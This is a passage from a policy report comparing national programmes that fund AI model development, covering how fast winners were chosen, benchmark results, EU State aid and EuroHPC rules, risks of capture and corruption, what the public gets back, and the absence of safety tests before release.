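| Japan, Noetra | 98 | None yet | Unpublished | 1 | 1.4 × 10²⁷ a year from mid-2028 | None yet |
| Japan, GENIAC's third call | About 120 | About 240, at the end of the cycle | None found | 16 in the next call | 1.6 × 10²⁴ in one earlier award | No common test |
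| EU, Frontier challenge | 126 | None yet | Unpublished | 1 | Up to 1.2 × 10²⁵ | None yet |
| EU, Large AI challenge | About 210 | About 450 | 94 | 5 | 9 × 10²³ for the main winners | TildeOpen LLM |

A quick decision doesn't guarantee that a model will be developed quickly. Canada chose Cohere in a day, but two years later the government had still not published an opening date for the data centre. Tilde waited about three months for access to its supercomputer and then took another six to begin training. Noetra's own cluster should start running two years after Noetra was selected.

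South Korea's contest was the fastest from start to finish. SK Telecom unveiled its first entry on 27 December 2025, 190 days after the call opened (company announcement carried by AAP, *SK Telecom Unveils A.X K1, Korea's First 500B-Scale Hyperscale AI Model*). It had two advantages that a start-up would lack. It owned the chips and, like LG and Naver, had trained language models before ChatGPT existed, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis's *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026).

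In several programmes, choosing the winner took less time than getting the chips to work. A ministry in a hurry would save more time by securing the machines before opening a competition than by skipping it.

### What a late start costs

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score on it has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, in close to a straight line. The cost of a delay on this scale is:

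points lost = 14 × days of delay ÷ 365

The EU's Frontier challenge took 126 days from launch to winner, and the trend in model scores implies a rise of 4.8 points in that time. Actual scores rose by a similar amount over one period of exactly that length, from 150.0 for OpenAI's GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 to 155.1 for GPT-5.2 Pro on 11 December. On the same trend, SPRIND's 78 days correspond to 3 points, the Korean contest's 45 days to less than 2, and a six-month delay to 7.

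The Korean frontier project is on course for a wait of about that long. Officials announced the 4.7 trillion won plan on 8 September 2026, according to The Korea Herald's *Science ministry to inject $3.49 bl for AI model* (2026). If the ministry chooses a recipient in February and work begins in March, the wait will have been nearly six months. Some of that wait was unavoidable, because parliament didn't approve the money until December.

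Keeping the same position relative to the largest training runs also gets more expensive over time. Epoch AI's trend shows training costs rising 3.5-fold each year, which is a 54% increase over 126 days. For the EU's award, worth $20 million to $26 million at commercial rates, that would add $11 million to $14 million.

I would treat both figures as upper limits. A team that starts four months late can use methods published in those four months, and perhaps better chips. If these let it improve as fast as the frontier does, its model will be just as close to the best when it arrives, and the only loss to the country will be four months without it. Applicants can also keep working during the selection. SK Telecom could train on its own chips during a long one, but a start-up that depends on the award can do very little.

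### Training while the judges decide

The EU took 126 days to choose a winner. Applicants had 59 days to write proposals, and the Commission spent the other 67 judging them. Nobody could use the award during that time. In South Korea, most of the judging overlapped with training, and the three teams that survived the January 2026 cut continued immediately. All five original teams had a model to show 193 days after the South Korean call opened. The EU challenge reached the same point on 25 August 2026, about two months after the winner was chosen, with the winner's model still planned for 2027.

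An elimination contest achieves this speed but uses chips on teams that it later drops. South Korea's contest should use about 60,000 GPU-months from the second stage to the end of 2027, and roughly 15,000 of them, a quarter of the total, will go to teams that don't reach the final. The EU lost a similar share of time, since its 126-day wait was about a quarter of the period from the launch of its challenge to the end of a one-year award, if the year began on the day of the announcement. But EuroHPC's machines could do other work while the Commission decided, so the wait wasted no computing power.

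South Korea's quarter also produced better evidence about the teams. The EU could have gathered some of this evidence without a longer contest if it had given its three or four best applicants a small computing allocation for pilot models during the 67 days of judging.

### The models on one index

The Artificial Analysis index is the most convenient common test, but its scores are comparable only within the same version. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 66 on 1 September 2026 and 53 after Artificial Analysis introduced harder tests later that month. LG's first contest model scored 32 in January, according to The Korea Times (2026), and its much larger second model scored 31 in August, which doesn't mean the second model is worse.

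All four of South Korea's second-stage models and many foreign models have scores on the August version. The American scores below come from Artificial Analysis (2026), the Chinese ones from Willison's *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* (2026), and the Korean ones from Money Today (2026) and the contest itself.

| Model | Developer | Score, August version |
|---|---|---|
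| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic, US | 66 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic, US | 63 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, US | 61 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai, China | 53 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek, China | 53 |
| Motif 3 | Motif, South Korean contest | 47 |
| Solar Pro 4 | Upstage, sold outside the contest | 42 |
| Solar Open 2 | Upstage, South Korean contest | 37 |
| A.X K2 | SK Telecom, South Korean contest | 35 |
| K-EXAONE 2.0 | LG, South Korean contest | 31 |

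Opus 5 was the best of these when the ministry announced its result on 18 August, so the contest's original target of 95% of the best model's score required about 60. Motif reached 75% of Opus 5's score and Upstage's contest model reached 59%. Lee reported that Vice Minister Ryu said that day the gap with the world's best models had narrowed since the first stage.

Privately funded European developers were no further ahead. Motif 3 and Solar Pro 4 had the highest scores outside the United States and China in late August, so every European model, including Mistral's, must have scored below 42. Multiverse announced a score of 43 for Quasar in September, possibly on a slightly different version of the test, and Mistral Large 4 followed in October. On Epoch AI's scale, Mistral Medium 3.5 scored 142.5 in April 2026, about the level OpenAI's o1 had reached 16 months earlier.

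Epoch AI's data contains no Korean models, but eight models have scores on both scales. A straight line fitted to those eight puts Motif 3 at about 151, a score the frontier trend passed in September 2025. By this rough estimate, Motif was a year behind the frontier and about 11 points below the summer's best model. The EU's 126-day selection process would equal over two-fifths of that time gap.

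The Korean models look much weaker on the current version of the index, introduced in the autumn. SK Telecom's model fell from 35 to 9, against a median of 23 for open models of similar size (Artificial Analysis' *A.X-K2*). Solar Pro 4 fell from 42 to 14 (Artificial Analysis' *Solar Pro 4*). GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI has since replaced, scores 57 (Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*).

Artificial Analysis gives zero to a coding answer that fails any essential check, and to a model whose rating for office work falls below a set level. Weaker models therefore lose nearly all the credit for work they almost complete, so SK Telecom's score, a sixth of Astra's, does not mean its model has a sixth of the ability. This may still be the right way to mark work for a customer who needs it finished.

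Motif's later score also bears on the suspicion that it had tuned its model to the index. Opper's *Motif 3*, a vendor's page, gives the model 33.6 on a version of the index between August's and the current one, a fall of 28%. DeepSeek V4 Pro fell by 32% on the September version. If the two versions are the same, Motif's score fell about as much as a much larger rival's when some of the tests changed. That is mild evidence against heavy tuning, but it isn't conclusive because many of the tests had carried over.

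The other programmes are harder to compare. EUROPA, Noetra and SPRIND's teams have no models from their awards yet. Sarvam and Tilde built models for Indian and European languages respectively, which this mainly English index doesn't measure. Artificial Analysis runs a separate multilingual test that includes Korean, Japanese and Hindi, but it covers only six of the EU's 24 official languages. Switzerland's publicly developed Apertus has one of the highest openness scores, 89 out of 100, but no current intelligence score (Artificial Analysis).

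### Why the scores can't rank the funding methods

The elimination contest may not fully explain South Korea's lead over Europe, because some of the teams were already strong. In July 2025, before the ministry had chosen any teams, Upstage's Solar Pro 2 ranked 12th in the world on the index (The Asia Business Daily's *Korean Models Stand Out in the Era of Sovereign AI*). Motif had the highest Korean score in December 2025, two months before it received any of the contest's chips, and Naver Cloud was one point behind (The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Cloud Inference AI Model Listed on Global Benchmark*), though both Motif and Naver Cloud have since been eliminated from the contest.

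Public and private work are also hard to separate inside one company. Artificial Analysis' *Korean AI lab Upstage has released Solar Pro 4* (2026) reports that Upstage's commercial model rose from 14 to 42 between April and August 2026. Over those months, Upstage had 768 public GPUs for its contest model. What it learned from using them probably helped the commercial model, but it also had money from its own investors. Upstage released the weights of Solar Open 2 but not those of Solar Pro 4, the better model.

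The countries also differ in budget, talent, language and starting date. Eight programmes, four of which have produced no model clearly linked to an award, are too few to adjust for all these differences. A fairer test would compare teams that narrowly won with teams that narrowly lost, as Howell did for energy grants. South Korea has one such pair, Motif and Trillion Labs, which is far too few for this test.

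The Korean results do support the narrower conclusion that an award the size of the EU's Frontier award can produce a model about a year behind the frontier if it goes to the right team. Kan and colleagues estimate that Motif spent about $15 million on compute for Motif 3, including experiments, which is less than the commercial value of the EU award.

### Losers and newcomers

Finding the right team was partly luck. Reviewers working from plans and presentations passed Motif over in 2025, and it got in later only through the extra call. By August 2026 it led the remaining original teams by at least 10 points. This is a single case, but it shows how little a proposal can reveal. A contest that had stopped at the proposal stage would have missed Motif.

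Motif is also the clearest example of a little-known company emerging through one of these programmes. It has fewer than 30 employees, and its first pretrained model had 2.6 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of Motif 3's size. Sarvam and Tilde were small companies too, and SPRIND has funded several new ones. Support for a single recipient has mostly gone to established companies or, in Noetra's case, to a new company that established ones set up.

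Losing hurts small developers much more than large ones. Naver Cloud won other public work after its elimination, and Naver is building a one-gigawatt data centre as part of a $919 billion national programme announced in July 2026. That site will have about 500 times as much power as Motif's 768 GPUs, which drew less than two megawatts according to Kan and colleagues' figures. Motif had raised only $17 million by September 2026, well short of the rental value of the GPUs it missed out on in the third stage.

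Motif finished the full version of its model around the time of its elimination, so it didn't stop work immediately. Kan and colleagues speculate that it may have to leave South Korea to find money and chips, though it can still apply to the frontier project, alone or in an alliance. If it leaves, another country will benefit from a team that the South Korean state paid to train.

A weaker placing need not end a company's progress. Multiverse received the smallest award in the EU's first challenge and later released Quasar, a larger model than any that the four main winners have linked to the prize. The award can have supplied at most a small part of the resources needed to build Quasar.

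### Private money after an award

Several winners raised large sums soon afterwards. Investors valued Sarvam at $1.5 billion about 14 months after its selection. Domyn raised $1.1 billion within two months of EUROPA's win, and Cohere's valuation more than tripled between September 2025 and October 2026.

An award may have reassured these investors, but judges and investors look for the same things, so the winners are often companies that would have raised money anyway. Domyn's lenders, for example, are unlikely to have arranged such a large round in only two months.

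The evidence from South Korea's contest is thinner. *Upstage vs. the giants*, an undated YesPress profile, lists a $45 million funding round for Upstage that included Amazon and AMD. But the round seems to date from about the time of the first selection, too early to count as a result of winning.

Foreign investment may have counted against Motif. Kan and colleagues heard that some expert judges worried that foreign investors could take its technology abroad. This account is second-hand, and Upstage advanced despite having two American companies among its investors. If the judges did mark Motif down for this reason, they penalised a start-up for raising the private capital that public support is supposed to attract. The worry also makes little sense because anyone abroad can download the model's weights.

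## Who answers for the choice

The Korean ministry published the experts' scores but not the reasons for them, so nobody outside the ministry can check whether Motif lost marks because of its foreign investors. Governments have several ways to make such choices easier to check. Most work better in an open competition than with direct funding, because losing applicants have a reason to ask questions.

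| Safeguard | In a contest | In a direct award |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria and scores | Bidders can compare marks, provided the criteria come out early | There are no rival scores, so officials must publish their reasons and a price comparison |
| Independent judges | They rank several bids | They can only review one plan |
| Conflict-of-interest checks | Mostly concern judges | Mostly concern officials, ministers and lobbyists |
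| Appeals | Losing bidders can object | Nobody has formally lost |
| Audit | Works | Works equally well |
| Power to stop payment | Strong while other teams are still at work | Weak if the country has no second developer |

An appeal is of little use if the reply gives no reasons, as happened with Motif's. Oversight of direct awards depends more on parliament, and members in Seoul and Ottawa have struggled to obtain documents or terms from their governments.

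Audits don't need a losing bidder, but their scope is usually narrow. *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (Council of the EU, 2021), the law behind EuroHPC, requires each supercomputer's host to have a certified procedure for auditing running costs and users' hours, and to report to EuroHPC's board by 31 January each year. That should reveal whether a company used more time than it was awarded, but not whether it trained anything useful. According to EuroHPC JU, users of the EU's AI Factories must also file a report when their time runs out. Publishing a short version of each report would help show whether the training produced anything useful.

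### What EU law counts as aid

EU State aid law lets the European Commission forbid member states' subsidies to companies, a further safeguard that South Korea, Japan, India and Canada lack. The basic rules are in Articles 107 and 108 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU.

Suppose Germany gave a company of its choice two million free GPU-hours on JUPITER, from the part of the machine's time that Germany controls. This would be State aid if it met all of these conditions:

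- The recipient carries on a business. A company that sells access to its models does, while a university doing independent research generally doesn't.
- The support comes from a member state's resources. Machine time counts, as do cash, cheap loans and tax breaks.
- It gives the recipient an advantage that the market wouldn't. Free hours do this, but hours sold at the market price don't.
- It favours particular companies or industries.
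- It could distort competition and affect trade between member states. This is easy to satisfy for AI models, which companies sell across borders.

Germany would then have to notify the European Commission and wait for approval, unless an exemption applied. If it went ahead without approval and the Commission found the aid incompatible with EU law, Germany would have to recover the value of the hours from the company, with interest. The company would also have trouble getting more aid until it repaid. Under the Commission's draft rules, a national scheme can qualify for the general exemption only if it explicitly excludes companies with an unpaid recovery order from the same country.

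A competitor can complain to the Commission or go to a national court even if no competition was held. This is probably the most useful part of the system for direct awards.

State aid law concerns the resources of member states, so it doesn't cover EuroHPC's own share of machine time, which EU bodies control. The regulation requires only that EU funding be "consistent with State aid principles", so that it doesn't crowd out private money or keep inefficient firms in business. The Commission therefore has to approve many national awards, but its own awards, including those from the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, are not subject to an equivalent check.

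### When support is lawful

Computing power that a government gives away is still aid when it is awarded through an open contest, because the winner gains an advantage however fair the judging was. An open tender to buy something is different, because the bidding is good evidence that the government paid a market price and so gave the seller no special advantage.

SPRIND seems to use the purchase route, buying research services from its teams. It quotes its awards "plus VAT", a tax on sales that doesn't normally apply to a plain grant.

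Under a similar test for share purchases, a state that invests on the same terms as private investors generally gives no aid. Canada's 2026 purchase of Cohere shares might pass, but outsiders can't tell while the terms are secret. Canada's earlier C$240 million for Cohere would almost certainly have counted as aid if an EU country had given it.

Aid can still be lawful in three main ways. A company may receive up to €300,000 over three years without the Commission's approval, which buys a little over 2 × 10²³ FLOP at the usual prices. Larger sums may fall under the General Block Exemption Regulation, which lets governments give listed kinds of aid without prior approval, as the European Commission's *Review of the General Block Exemption Regulation* explains. The Commission must weigh the benefits of any other aid against the harm to competition.

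The block exemption lets governments fund research, but the share of the cost they may cover falls as the work gets closer to a product. A government may pay for all of a fundamental research project, normally half of an industrial one and a quarter of experimental development, with supplements for smaller companies and for sharing results. Training a model for sale looks more like the last two, so a large developer couldn't normally get all of its compute free under this exemption. The exemption also caps the amount of aid, and the highest cap, for fundamental research, is €55 million per company and project. Cohere's first award, worth about €150 million, would have been far above that cap.

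These limits are about to change. The current regulation expires at the end of December 2026, and the draft replacement adds a category called "applied research", according to Lexxion's *The Draft New GBER*. *Observations from the Business Community and Civil Society*, by the EESC, the EU committee that represents employers, workers and other groups, gives 1 January 2027 as the replacement's starting date. The text was still a draft on 28 October, when a group of research universities commented on it in The Guild's *Universities call for smarter State aid rules to strengthen Europe’s innovation capacity* (2026). This leaves a ministry planning an award for early 2027 very little time to prepare for the final rules.

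### How EuroHPC treats companies

The 2021 regulation sorts users by what they do with the machine:

| User | Price | Duty to share results openly |
|---|---|---|
| Public bodies and researchers | Free | Yes |
| Companies working on projects funded by the main EU research and digital programmes | Free | Yes |
| Small and medium-sized companies doing their own innovation | Free, where appropriate | No |
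| Other commercial users | Market price | Not the main condition; they pay instead |

Paying customers can have at most 20% of the EU's share of each machine. The EU's share is itself at most half, so commercial use of its time can't exceed a tenth of the whole computer. (The Council has amended the regulation since. The Council of the EU opened the AI Factories to public and private users, including start-ups, in June 2024, and a 2026 amendment added much larger sites.)

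EUROPA presumably gets its computing time free because the Frontier challenge belongs to an EU-funded project. That would fit the requirement to publish its weights. The 2024 winners were all small or medium-sized companies, which the regulation exempts from open science when they do private innovation.

EuroHPC normally allocates free computing time by peer review, but the regulation allows exceptions. EuroHPC's board may set different rules for projects that are "strategic for the Union", and its director must grant direct access when the EU asks for it in an emergency or for security and defence. The regulation gives examples of strategic projects, such as a digital model of the Earth, but does not define the term. The EU could therefore probably have given a frontier developer computing time without a competition.

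For ordinary company applications, larger requests get more checking. LUMI promises a decision within four working days for experienced users who want up to 50,000 GPU-hours. Bigger requests go to a selection group, and EuroHPC JU (2026) lists a six-month peer review for the largest scientific projects. This is a sensible use of reviewers' time, since EUROPA's roughly 12 million hours are about 240 times the limit for the four-day route.

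EuroHPC JU (2025) reports that certain winners of the European Innovation Council, the EU's fund for start-ups, get priority and pass "without further evaluation". These companies have already won one competition, but this shortcut is harder to defend because a good business plan is weak evidence that a team can use thousands of GPUs. The industrial track can take up to 30% of EuroHPC's share of computing time, so the shortcut could matter if many winners used it.

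The AI Factories are a limited route to a commercial frontier model. *The European Union's AI Factories* (2025), Interface's policy brief on the first thirteen, found that they suit research on medium-sized models but can't support commercial AI at scale across the EU.

### Paying only for machines that work

The EU has chosen to buy computing time from private operators for its next and much larger sites. The EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) seeks seven groups to build "AI gigafactories", each with the equivalent of at least 75,000 H100s when complete. The EU has €1 billion for the first phase, and participating countries must at least match it. Bids were due on 12 November.

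The terms are the strictest of any programme covered here. Independent experts help score the bids, EuroHPC ranks them, and the tender documents explain how bids earn points on each criterion. A winner has up to 18 months to get its first machines running. Public payments start only after the machines pass a technical audit, and then continue for five years. The EU's purchases can't exceed 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, so private investors carry most of the risk.

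A public governance body must also approve any substantial change in a site's ownership, legal structure or finances. The published terms of Cohere's first award do not include this requirement. None of these terms requires a competition, and Canada could have included all of them in a negotiated contract.

If a country spends more than the EU does on extra computing time, the additional money must comply with the State aid rules.

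The tender determines who will run the machines but leaves open who gets to train models with the public computing hours. Operators must provide an undivided block of computing power for very large training runs, but only on a "best-efforts basis". That clause may matter more to a developer of frontier models than the total number of chips, and a firm reservation would have been much better.

### Favouritism and failing projects

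Economists have worried for decades about governments that back particular companies. *National Champions and Corruption* (Ades and Di Tella, 1997) starts from the problem of hold-up. A company that has already built a factory can't easily move it, so an official who controls its subsidies can demand a bribe. Investors who expect this invest less. Industrial policy therefore encourages investment through the support it provides, but discourages it through the corruption that comes with that support.

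Ades and Di Tella found more corruption in countries with active industrial policies. They estimated that corruption reduces the effect of industrial policy on investment to between 56% and 84% of what it would otherwise be. If benefits are proportional to investment, a subsidy programme would need benefits, before corruption, of about 1.2 to 1.8 times its cost to break even.

The estimate is a poor guide to the exact loss in a modern AI programme. It comes from comparisons between countries, and corrupt governments may favour industrial policy more. The disputes in Korea, Japan and Canada have also been about conflicts of interest and secrecy rather than bribes. But an AI developer that needs the same ministry to supply its next thousand chips does face the hold-up problem. Even the lowest estimate leaves more than half of the benefit, which is a reason to add safeguards to industrial policy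 rather than abandon it.

Linda Cohen and Roger Noll studied what happens after the choice in *The Technology Pork Barrel* (1991), a book on six large American programmes to develop commercial technology. They judged only NASA's work on communications satellites clearly worth the effort, and NASA ended it in the early 1970s. The other programmes included a supersonic airliner, synthetic fuels and the Clinch River nuclear reactor. Clinch River's estimated cost rose from about $400 million in 1971 to over $3 billion a decade later, but Congress didn't end the project until 1983, and the reactor was never built.

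Their explanation is that politicians can cut a small research project, even a promising one, because it has few defenders. Once a project becomes large, it supports contractors and jobs in many districts, whose representatives will fight to keep it even if it is failing.

Noetra looks exposed to this problem because it has 44 investors and the spending on its hardware will likely come early. Canada has tied its Cohere investment to 1,000 jobs, which would give politicians a reason to continue even if the models were poor. SPRIND and the Korean contest are better protected because they drop teams on a schedule, which doesn't require anyone to admit a scandal or a failure.

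Staged elimination makes it easier to stop funding a team than to end the programme. Korea is still running a contest that its own officials consider too small. The ministry would be in a stronger position if it had said in 2025 what result would lead it to end the contest.

### How a contest can be captured

Officials can favour a chosen company in an open competition too, without anyone changing a score. They only have to write entry rules that few other companies can meet, or appoint judges who already share their preference.

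The EU's track-record rule and Japan's 29-day call both left few possible bidders. Entry rules also kept public universities from leading a bid in either of the EU's two contests, although two public universities built Switzerland's Apertus.

None of this proves that officials wanted a particular winner. To test whether a competition is open, they could publish, with the call, how many organisations they believe could qualify. If only one or two could, the government should admit that it is making a direct award and negotiate the terms accordingly.

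Judges are a harder problem because the people who understand frontier models mostly work for companies with something to gain. SPRIND's jury includes the chief executive of the AI company General Intuition and the chief scientist of the robotics company Nomagic, and SPRIND says its jurors also include investors in new technology. Such jurors can spot an empty technical claim, but they might also one day compete with a team, hire its staff or buy its shares. SPRIND already names its jurors, and it could also publish their financial interests and list those who did not take part in each vote.

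SPRIND says the jury assists it, so SPRIND seems to make the final choice. This helps accountability if SPRIND publishes any case in which it overrules the jury. Otherwise, SPRIND and the jury can blame each other for a bad decision.

Open competitions seem easier to protect from capture than direct awards, mainly because the entry rules are public and excluded companies can complain before the deadline. Lobbying for a direct award can happen entirely in private. Davies and Vipra recommend insulating compute policy from industry lobbying. In practice, that would mean at least disclosing ministers' meetings with any company that later receives an award.

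### What the public gets back

Davies and Vipra use the term "value capture" for the risk that companies keep most of the benefit of public compute. The programmes guard against it in very different ways:

| Programme | Main return to the public | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea, contest | Open weights | Each company sets its own licence |
| South Korea, frontier project | Shares | The size of the stake and any rights to the model are undecided |
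| EU, Large AI challenge | A model for non-commercial use, or published findings | Winners could withhold the model |
| EU, Frontier challenge | Open weights and architecture | No published share of any profit |
| Germany, SPRIND | Nothing specified beyond the teams' work | No shares |
| Japan, Noetra | State-owned intellectual property and weights for use in Japan | Unclear how the weights will stay in Japan |
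| India, foundation models | A permanent licence for public use, and some shares | No general duty to publish |
| Canada, Cohere | Shares, jobs and local investment, from the second deal | No published rights to the models |
| EU, gigafactories | Reserved computing time | Private operators own the machines |

Open weights are the best return if the aim is for many people to use the model. A company can't take them back after a sale or bankruptcy. They bring in no money, though, and foreign competitors get them too. Shares make more sense when the state is helping to build a valuable company, but they are worthless if the company fails.

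Reserved computing time could make the other returns more useful. The European Commission expects public authorities and businesses across Europe to use the Frontier challenge's open models, but few of them will own enough GPUs to run a model with 500 billion parameters. In the gigafactories' first contracts, 40% to 50% of the public's computing time will go to ready-made AI services for users such as small companies and public offices. Those services could run EUROPA's model if it turns out to be good enough.

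### Safety tests before release

None of these programmes appears to make payment depend on a finished model passing a safety test before release.

The EU comes closest. According to Cineca's summary, the Frontier challenge requires full compliance with the EU's AI Act, which places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then test the model for serious risks, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties apply even if the developer releases the weights.

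EUROPA's award provides up to about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so its model could end up above or below the threshold. If Domyn also uses its own cluster, the model will almost certainly exceed it. The Commission can fine a developer that breaks these rules, but the published terms of the award include no separate penalty. By the time anyone can test the finished model, EUROPA will have used most of its computing time, leaving little to withhold.

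Other European conditions apply earlier. When the Commission proposed the AI Factories, it said start-ups would have to propose "trustworthy and ethical" AI to use them, according to Science|Business' *Commission proposes ‘artificial intelligence factories’*, so the check would apply to a plan, before there was a model to test. The gigafactories must comply with the AI Act and screen their users, including those who come through a large cloud company, but the audit that triggers payment covers the machines.

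South Korea tests finished models, but a poor safety result only lowers a model's score. In August, safety was one of seven areas in a test worth 15 of the 100 points. If the areas had equal weight, a model that failed safety completely would have lost about 2 points and could still have won. India's judges considered ethics in the proposals. None of the seven published criteria for Japan's large project was about safety, and SPRIND's public description of its challenge doesn't mention a safety test. Cohere has agreed to keep working with the Canadian AI Safety Institute, but there is no published requirement that it pass the institute's tests.

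This is a serious gap for programmes that require open weights, because a developer can't recall a model after others have downloaded it. Governments could close it fairly cheaply. SPRIND and Canada pay in stages and could hold back the last payment until independent testers had reported. South Korea could require a minimum safety score to enter the next stage. The EU offers only computing time, so it would need to reserve some for work after the tests, or refuse more to a developer that released its model without them.
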